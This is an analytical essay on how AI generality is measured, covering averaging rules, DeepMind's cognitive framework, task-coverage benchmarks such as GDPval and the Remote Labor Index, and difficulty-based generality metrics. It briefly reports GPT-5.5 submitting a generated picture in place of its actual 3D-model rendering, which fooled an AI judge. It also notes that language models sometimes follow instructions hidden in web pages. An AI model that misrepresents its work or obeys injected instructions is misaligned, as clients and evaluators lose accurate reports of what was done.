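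The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so a perfect score in one domain can offset a zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. They provide the total for convenience and recommend publishing the ten domain scores with it.

A geometric mean is much less forgiving. It multiplies the ten domain scores $s_i$ together and takes the tenth root:

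$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10}$$

Multiplying the domain scores together gives zero if any one of them is zero. GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has one, so both models score 0% and the 30-point gap between them disappears. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no sensible average could put GPT-4 ahead. But whether GPT-5 looks twice as general as GPT-4 or equally general depends on how the scores are combined.

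The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%.

### A measure of coherence

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one kind of mean by averaging over many. The generalized mean of $n$ domain scores is

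$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When $p$ is 1, $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which penalises low scores more, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises them more again. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, $M_p$ approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18. A system with 50 in both domains gets 50 from all three.

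The coherence score is the average of $M_p$ as $p$ runs from −1 to 1:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

The system with 90 and 10 gets a coherence score of 31.5, while the balanced one keeps its 50. To stop the calculation from breaking down, Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny floor of $10^{-6}$. The results for the two GPT models are:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p=1$) | 27% | 58% |
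| $p=0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p=0$) | 0% | 16% |
| $p=-0.5$ | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, a negligible one point above the published total. The geometric mean of 16% is more misleading, because it would be 0% without the floor used in place of zero scores. The 16% figure matches a floor of $10^{-6}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 100 that the formula specifies, the same floor would give about 10%. The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor, and with true zeros GPT-5's falls only from 24% to about 22%.

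The argument for penalising imbalance is that mental abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning, and learning requires lasting memory, so a system that lacks one ability entirely may fail at many tasks that seem unrelated to it. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales. Claude Opus 5 has since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2, but that score doesn't show whether it can remember a conversation from last week.

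It is harder to decide how much one gap should lower the score. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90% and a coherence score of about 38%. A system that scores 38% in every domain also has a coherence score of 38%. Someone who thinks general intelligence is impossible without lasting memory may accept that tie, but it will probably seem odd to anyone who wants to know how many kinds of task a system can handle, since the first system would presumably handle far more.

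The result also depends on the level at which the tester applies the geometric mean. Each domain score is a sum of points for narrower abilities. When Fourati takes geometric means of those abilities instead, GPT-5's hearing score drops from 60% to almost zero and its reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or 5% if the narrower abilities have equal weights. Fourati treats this as a sign that the domain scores are inflated. It could equally mean that the geometric mean is poorly suited to fine divisions, because any system is more likely to score zero on at least one ability when the abilities are divided more finely.

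### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts, including the AGI score, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their March 2026 framework draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
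|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters while noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping information over time and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
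| Executive functions | Planning, holding back a response, switching approach |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular subject |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

Testers would first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that the system has never seen them or their solutions, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a model can do unusually well or badly at, say, multiple-choice questions. Next, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers would plot the system's percentile on each faculty. Unlike a 57% on the AGI score, these percentiles have a clear meaning for anyone who knows who was in the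 sample.

Testers still need a rule for combining the task results for each faculty into one score. They could average the results or use item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty together. Burnell and colleagues don't specify a method, but they want every percentile to include a margin of uncertainty that accounts for poorly written tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, and models that answer differently each time.

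The paper's three profiles are all of hypothetical systems and illustrate what a result would look like. One system has serious weaknesses. On every faculty, the second scores above the human median and the third outscores everyone in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues' framework separates what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as taking risks or acting against human values. They leave propensities for other tests. This suits a study of controllability because it keeps a system's profile from overlapping with a measure of controllability.

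### What the Kaggle competition produced

Good tests already exist for some faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 they invited the public to build tests for these five through Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. The prizes totalled $200,000, including four grand prizes of $25,000 each, with results due on 1 June.

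Public accounts of the results are sparse. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that one grand prize went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News alleged that another winning entry was AI-generated. Forum complaints are poor evidence of whether a benchmark works, and the piece uses the story mainly to warn people who build software with AI tools. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes winning a track prize with a partner for a test of executive functions.

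At least one entrant published scores for recent models. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) tested metacognition in seven models with 100 items, each run three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.53, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-27B scored lowest at 0.30. These are the entrant's own figures and cover one faculty. Including them in a profile would require knowing how a representative sample of adults does on the same items.

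The competition does not appear to have produced a complete profile of any real system. A later DeepMind benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It has 544 prompts and came out on 24 November 2026. It could help with the problem of answers that vary between runs, but a reliability score doesn't show where a system ranks among people on each of the ten faculties.

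### How well human abilities fit machines

The CHC model describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. For people, a broad score is a fair summary because the narrow abilities under it tend to go together. Someone who can transcribe speech perfectly, for example, can almost certainly hear a rhyme. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or phonetic tasks such as deciding whether two made-up words rhyme. Its overall hearing score of 60% therefore describes hardly any of the narrow abilities it covers.

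Factor analysis relies on differences between people, so it can also miss abilities that every healthy adult has to much the same degree. For example, nearly everyone can tell their own plans apart from a sentence they have just read, so there is little reason for an intelligence test to measure this ability. But language models sometimes fail to make this distinction and follow instructions hidden in a web page.

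Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. They also think that testing narrow abilities one at a time makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues, however, expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point and accept that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

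These replies are convincing if "general" means "as versatile as a human". They are less convincing if it means "able to handle many kinds of task", because a machine might do a task without the ability that people use for it.

The two frameworks also list different abilities. The AGI score has no separate domain for social skills, though Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their tests of common sense, facial expressions and other people's beliefs cover them. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, so faster chips could raise a model's total without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but not count it among their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

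Weighting the domains equally can also change a score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics made up half the total and the other seven domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 68% and GPT-4 36%. If the two long-term memory domains made up half instead, the scores would be 43% and 24%. The weights within domains are less visible but also affect the score. Transcribing speech is worth four points, calculus is worth two, and planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one each.

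Tools make it unclear which ability a test measures. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as keeping a whole project in working memory because the model can't store long-term memories, or searching the web because its recall is unreliable. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient, break down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context, and make a system look more general than it is. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its tools, but decide for each test which tools would invalidate the result.

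The disagreement matters most for memory. A chatbot that saves notes between conversations could look up the address its user mentioned that morning. A strict grader might not count the notes as memory and give it no points, while a lenient grader might give it one. A single point would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

### Systems with a score

Few systems have any of these scores, and most of the scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Fourati calculated coherence scores for four models besides the two GPT models, but used 17 ordinary AI benchmarks instead of the ten human abilities, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

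| Measure | Systems with a score |
|---|---|
| AGI score | GPT-4, GPT-5 |
| Coherence over the ten domains | GPT-4, GPT-5 |
| Coherence over 17 benchmarks | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | None |
| One entrant's metacognition test | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-3-27B |

Two systems, GPT-4 and GPT-5, are too few to study how generality relates to controllability. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the correlation between AGI score and controllability would be exactly 1 or −1 unless the two models were equally controllable. With the geometric mean, the correlation would be undefined because both models score zero.

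## Counting the tasks a system can do

A machine may do a task without the mental ability people would use for it, so tests of human abilities can miss some of what it can do. A more direct measure is task coverage, which is the number or share of listed tasks on which a system reaches a performance threshold.

### The formula

Suppose a list has $n$ tasks. Let $x_i$ be the system's score on task $i$ and $\theta_i$ the threshold for that task. The expression $\mathbf{1}[x_i \ge \theta_i]$ equals 1 if the system reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The count $N$ and the share $C$ are

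$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \ge \theta_i] \qquad\qquad C = \frac{N}{n}$$

If some tasks matter more than others, each gets a weight $w_i$, and the share becomes

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \mathbf{1}[x_i \ge \theta_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

A task's weight could be its price, the hours of work it takes or how often people need it done. Suppose a list contains translating a letter for $50, editing a video for $400 and designing a ring for $550. A system that can only translate the letter covers 33% of the tasks, or 5% when they are weighted by price.

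### Gato and its 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known early count. It describes Gato, a single neural network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It turned words, image patches, joint movements and button presses into one long sequence of numbers and learned to predict what came next, much as a language model does with text. For the control tasks, it learned by imitating recordings of specialist AI agents.

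Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each of 604 simulated control tasks. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant acting at random and 100 meant matching the specialist agent for that task. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks, or about three quarters of them.

The "expert" in this comparison is another program, so half of expert level isn't a human standard. Gato reached the average human score on 23 of the 51 Atari games in the standard set. It had trained on the tasks it was tested on, and by default each control test began with a recording of a successful attempt. The count therefore shows how much one network had learned to do, but gives little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task.

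The number 604 also depends heavily on how Reed and colleagues divided the tasks. It appears to be the sum of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images:

| Source | Tasks counted |
|---|---|
| DM Lab (moving around 3D worlds) | 254 |
| DM Control Suite (controlling simulated bodies), four versions | 110 |
| Atari games, two sets | 79 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 |
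| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 |
| Modular RL | 38 |
| Five smaller sources of control tasks | 24 |
| Text and image datasets | 8 |

DM Lab accounts for 42% of the total. The DM Control Suite appears four times, including once with images as input and twice in randomised versions. A huge collection of web pages, books, news articles and code counts as one task, the same as a single DM Lab level. By this count, a chatbot trained only on text would cover one task out of 604. If each family of control tasks counted as one task, there would be 11 control tasks, and DM Lab's share of them would fall from 43% to 9%.

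### Lists of economic work

Newer lists draw their tasks from the work people are paid to do, which gives testers a reason for including each one. *GDPval*, from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the usual score is the share of tasks on which they prefer the AI's work or call it a tie.

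*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed. The team bought most of these on the platform Upwork and added a few from elsewhere. After filtering, they had 240 projects worth $143,991 in total, including architectural plans, animations and video games. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

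Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared both lists with a third, APEX-Agents, for the research organisation Epoch AI:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Source | Written by experts | Real freelance projects | Written by experts and made hard for AI |
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly visual and audio work | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
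| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | People | An AI with a list of required facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the top GDPval score, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Newer models may well have passed it. On the RLI, the best system at launch in October 2025 scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher scores for three newer models: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

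Reports from July 2026, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put the top rate at 16.1%. No whole number of projects out of 240 gives that percentage, so the rate must have been calculated on a smaller set. The 15.8% rate corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from both better models and a better harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

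The score also depends on the judge. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge can't discover this without opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for ranking systems but not for measuring the share of work a system can do.

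### Counting projects or dollars

The first RLI results include both the number of successful projects and their value, so they show how weights can change a ranking:

| System | Projects completed | Share of projects | Share of dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
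| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5, but GPT-5's projects were worth more in total. A difference of one project is weak evidence of how the two models compare. Every system completed a smaller share of the projects by value than by number, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much AI could reduce the cost of the whole list, which they call autoflation. If $h_i$ is the freelancer's price and $a_i$ the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, then

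$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(h_i, a_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

A failed attempt counts as having infinite cost, so the freelancer's price stays in the sum. Summing costs gives expensive projects more weight. Scale Labs, which co-developed the benchmark, describes a similar "cost savings" score on its web page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. That score averages the percentage saved on each project, so halving the cost of a $20 job counts as much as halving the cost of a $10,000 one.

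### How 71% and 2.5% can describe the same model

At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks, while its automation rate on the RLI was 2.5%. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so the threshold for success probably explains little of the gap.

The kind of work explains more of the difference between GDPval and RLI results. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document or spreadsheet, which language models produce well. RLI projects often require video, sound or 3D models. When Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations, they found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successful projects were mainly audio editing, image generation, report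 writing and interactive charts.

The choice of tasks widened the difference. Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ended with projects from 23. They left out some work, including back-end programming, because they couldn't easily display it for judges in a web browser. Back-end programming is text-based and might have suited language models better than animation does. GDPval covers 44 occupations, but Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. GDPval counts a nurse's report and an engineer's report as different tasks, though a language model may need much the same skills for both.

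RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, which Brand and Burnham gave as one reason for the low scores. But the Center for AI Safety later found that success rates within the RLI did not fall as human working time rose, so project length seems less important than this comparison suggests. For example, models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some coding projects in minutes when a person would need hours.

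Neither percentage is the share of the economy that AI could take over. The RLI excludes tutoring and project management because they require contact with clients or colleagues. The tasks on all three lists are self-contained and have fixed instructions, whereas employees can ask what the client meant and revise their work after feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI replaces whole occupations.

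### Definitions that leave out the list

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a coverage definition, but it doesn't list the tasks to be covered. It weights work by economic value, uses human performance as the threshold, and requires systems to exceed that threshold on "most" of the work. To apply the definition, someone would have to decide what work to include and how to value it.

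That list would soon change. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of people who did calculations for a living until the electronic calculator took over their work. They could learn other jobs, but the calculator couldn't. If it were scored against a list of jobs from before its invention, the calculator would get credit for work that nobody was paid to do any more. But if testers keep the list up to date, they drop tasks as machines make them cheap, so a system could improve every year and still cover the same share of the list.

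The EU AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The phrase doesn't specify how many tasks make a range "wide" or what makes two tasks "distinct". A model that translates among 100 languages performs one task if all translation counts as a single task, or 9,900 if each language pair counts separately in each direction. The counting method matters for a model that does many variations of one thing, but it may not matter for a large chatbot, which would qualify under almost any count.

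### What counts as one task

Splitting a task into smaller ones can reverse the ranking of two systems even though neither system has changed. Suppose system A passes six tasks on a list of ten and system B passes five. One of B's successes is "produce a company's annual accounts", which A fails. If a tester splits that task into ten steps, and B passes all of them while A passes none, B now passes 14 of 19 tasks and A still passes six.

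Weights can prevent this. If the ten steps share the original task's weight, A's score returns to 60% and B's to 50%. But if A can do eight of the ten steps, its score rises to 68%. The increase is useful information about A, but a client who wanted finished accounts still wouldn't have them.

A system that can do every listed step of a job may still be unable to do the job. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that sociologists have repeatedly found that workers do more than their written instructions describe. People also know how to do many things they can't put into rules. A list of steps may therefore omit what makes the job difficult.

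Near-duplicate tasks raise the count much as splitting a task does. If Gato can control a simulated body from a list of joint positions and also from a picture, that is arguably one skill with two kinds of input. Grouping similar tasks and giving each group the weight of one task would reduce the problem, but someone has to decide which tasks belong together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels have the same difficulty because they count task domains.

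El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards calling a system general if outside users can request many tasks from it, and suggest counting the functions it offers to other software. Microsoft 365 would score very well on this count because it includes documents, spreadsheets, email and calendars. A language model whose only function is to predict the next piece of text would count as specialised, however many things people use it for. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the count is not fully rigorous, because some functions are more general than others.

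Their count is reasonable for describing what a product officially offers, but it depends on how the developer packages the system. A developer could put 100 single-purpose programs behind one menu and have a system with 100 functions. Counting only the functions that do something on an independent list reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, so a tester who wants to exclude bundles needs a further condition. One possible condition is that a single network with one set of learned values does everything, as Gato's developers emphasised theirs did. Another is that practice on some tasks must help the system with others.

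The threshold for success can change the result as much as the list of tasks does. On Meta-World's 45 tasks, Gato scored above 50% of expert level on 44, above 80% on 35 (78% of the tasks) and above 90% on only three (7%). The treatment of ties has a similar effect on GDPval, where GPT-5.2 Pro leads the ordinary GPT-5.2 by three percentage points if ties count as successes and by ten if only wins do.

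Moving the threshold can also reverse a ranking. The hypothetical mediocre assistant described earlier ranked first at the 50th percentile and last at the 90th.

Reed and colleagues handled this by plotting Gato's count at every threshold. A reader can then see whether a result depends on one convenient cut-off. Reducing the curve to one number brings back an old problem, however. For scores between 0 and 1, the average height of the curve is exactly the mean score:

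$$\int_0^1 C(\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Averaged over all thresholds, the assistant would score 55% and the uneven language model from the same example 65%, which are their mean percentiles. Averaging avoids having to choose a threshold, but the result measures overall performance and no longer distinguishes breadth from skill.

### Generality relative to a task distribution

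Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that these choices can't be avoided, because no system is general except in relation to a particular distribution of tasks. A task distribution gives each task a probability of coming up, which acts as its weight. Majumdar's definition of AGI also fixes the set of possible tasks, the way of measuring performance and the resources a system may use. Its breadth condition is

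$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mu$, and $\Pi$ is the performance of system $A$ with resources $B$. The system's weighted coverage must be at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted share of failures. Majumdar adds eight more conditions, including that the system learns within a task, benefits from earlier tasks, and rarely breaks the constraints its users set. A generality score that included the last condition would partly measure controllability, which would raise the score's correlation with controllability.

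Whether a system is general depends on the probability distribution over tasks. The proof uses a system that succeeds at one task and fails at another. This system satisfies the condition for generality if all the probability is on the first task, but not if it is all on the second.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can reverse the verdict. The theorem is weaker than this claim, because its proof moves more than $\delta$ of the probability to a task the system fails. Suppose the permitted failure rate $\delta$ is 10% and the system fails 4% of the time. Moving a share $\eta$ of the probability to a failed task raises the failure rate to $0.04(1-\eta)+\eta$, which exceeds 10% only if $\eta$ is more than 6.25%. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system was already at the limit.

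Another result is that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average score under any distribution is its score on its worst task, since the distribution could put all its weight there. Requiring generality under every possible distribution therefore means requiring good performance on every task, a standard that people would also fail.

A tester can respond to this objection by fixing the distribution of tasks in advance for a stated purpose. A company that wants to automate office work could sample last year's assignments, and a safety researcher could use the tasks that people will actually give the system. Majumdar grants that fixing the distribution makes the problem well defined, but only by giving up any claim to universality. Most users of a generality score can do without universality. The universal intelligence measure likewise depends on the choice of reference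 machine, but remains usable if everyone chooses the same one.

This reply also limits Majumdar's conclusion about forecasts. In this framework, a prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain year is meaningless if it specifies no tasks, but forecasters can still predict that a system will reach 90% on a named list of tasks by then. Majumdar further argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Even if this is right, testers can estimate a system's coverage by giving it a random sample of tasks.

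Fixing a list in advance mainly protects against choosing tasks after seeing which system does well on them. The list can still become outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened in that period.

Extending the list can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. Experts need a median of four hours for the new tasks, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's. Suppose a system passes 163 of the 220 public GDPval tasks and 33 of the new ones. Adding the new tasks raises its count from 163 to 196 but lowers its share from 74% to 65%, so a comparison over time has to use the same version of the list.

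### Systems scored on one list

The RLI has published scores for at least 14 systems:

| Round of tests | Automation rates |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The six systems in the table of completed projects above, from 0.8% to 2.5% |
| Later tests | Opus 4.6 4.2%, Opus 4.5 about 4%, Manus 1.6 Max 2.9%, GPT-5.2 2.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 1.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Fable 5 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3%, GPT-5.5 6.3% |

All 14 systems took the same list, but the harness improved between rounds, so only systems from the same round can reasonably be compared. In the October round, the best and worst systems were four projects apart. The latest round has wider gaps but only three systems. If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, Fable 5's score would have a margin of error of about ±4.6 percentage points. Its lead over the other two looks too large to be chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and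 GPT-5.5 could easily be.

There appears to be no published RLI score for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the strongest models on ARC-AGI-3. GDPval scores, by contrast, are far from zero, but they are harder to compare across systems because OpenAI tested its own models with web search and a tool for running code, and tested Claude through Anthropic's website. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI gave no details of how it ran Gemini or Grok.

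## Separating breadth from overall ability

Most of the scores described so far, from universal intelligence to task coverage, rise with strength as well as breadth. When newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, these scores rank the models in much the same order. A researcher who finds that high scores go with poor controllability then can't tell whether breadth or strength explains the link.

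One alternative is to measure how much a system's results vary from task to task, but this can mislead when some tasks are harder than others. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) compare a calculator that can multiply only even numbers with one that can multiply any numbers up to a certain length. Both fail at some multiplications, but only the even-number calculator seems specialised, because its failures don't depend on how hard the multiplication is.

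### Success plotted against difficulty

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo therefore compare a system's results only among tasks of equal difficulty. If $\sigma^{[h]}$ is the standard deviation of its results on tasks of difficulty $h$, its generality is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sum_{h} \left(\sigma^{[h]}\right)^2}$$

A system that does equally well on all equally hard tasks has no variance in performance at any difficulty level, so its generality is infinite. In the paper's example, agent A is perfect up to difficulty 5 and agent B is perfect up to difficulty 2, and each fails at everything harder. They are equally general, but A is more capable and can do everything B can.

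The formula has a loophole. An agent that failed every easy task and passed every hard one would also have no variance at any level. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, closed it by using the shape of the whole curve. They plot the success rate $\psi(h)$ against difficulty and calculate four quantities:

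$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under the curve. $M$ is larger when more of the successes come from hard tasks. For a given capability, $M$ is lowest, at $\Psi^2/2$, when the system passes every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The spread $S$ measures how far the system is from that pattern, and generality, $\Gamma$, is the inverse of the spread. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a system whose success doesn't depend on difficulty.

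The table applies both formulas to A, B and two invented systems, on pass-or-fail tasks with ten levels of difficulty.

| System | Tasks passed | Capability | 2018 generality | 2021 generality | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to 5, none above | 5 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| B | All up to 2, none above | 2 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| Patchy | Half at every level | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
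| Upside-down | None up to 5, all above | 5 | Infinite | 0.14 | −1 |

A, Patchy and Upside-down each pass half of the tasks, so they have the same coverage, but the 2021 formula distinguishes them. Patchy might be a model that performs perfectly in half of its subjects and fails completely in the other half.

Neither formula penalises weakness. A program that fails everything has no spread, so it counts as infinitely general. A generality score therefore makes sense only alongside a capability score. The formulas also let the tester choose the tasks. Stockfish would probably get a very high generality score on a range of chess puzzles, because it would solve nearly all of them. The formulas measure how evenly a system performs across the chosen tasks, which indicates breadth only if those tasks are of many different kinds.

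Testers also have to decide how to measure a task's difficulty. Some tasks have a natural measure, such as the size of a maze or the number of smells a rat has to remember. Otherwise, testers can call a task difficult if most systems fail it, but this can hide a shared weakness. If every language model failed at reading clocks, clock reading would count as very difficult, and failing at it would hardly lower any model's generality score.

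### Where capability and generality come apart

Results from games, people and image classifiers show that the two measures can be nearly independent, though not on every test:

| Test | Who or what took it | Correlation of capability and generality |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | About 40 learning algorithms | −0.16 |
| General Video Game AI contest | 23 programs | −0.03 |
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
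| Letter series | 48 people | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | People, monkeys and six neural networks | 0.92 |
| Identifying iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Negative |

In the two game benchmarks, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also calculated how regular each system's results were without accounting for difficulty. More capable systems appeared much less regular, with correlations between ability and regularity of −0.68 and −0.84. This pattern nearly disappeared when they accounted for difficulty.

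For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues included two specialized programs that look for arithmetic progressions. Both solved some difficult series of that type but missed easy ones that followed other patterns. They were highly capable but less general than most people.

The 0.92 is less informative. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that it may be an artifact of the object recognition data, because the pictures covered only a small range of difficulty. A strong system that passes nearly everything in the test has too few failures to reveal much unevenness. Today's best language models might produce the same misleading result on easy benchmarks, though none of the six tests included a language model.

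### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate generality rather than intelligence. They object that intelligence has no stable definition and that scores on tests such as ARC-AGI don't reliably match which chatbots people prefer or how well models do practical tasks. In their view, intelligence tests usually rest on three assumptions: AI systems should handle many tasks, a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and a real underlying trait explains success. They would keep only the first.

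In their main illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds none that suits all three sports. The third optimises for all three and succeeds. But the third engineer knew about polo from the start, so the example doesn't show how to prepare for sports that nobody has listed. Someone still has to choose the tasks, as Majumdar's argument about task distributions implies.

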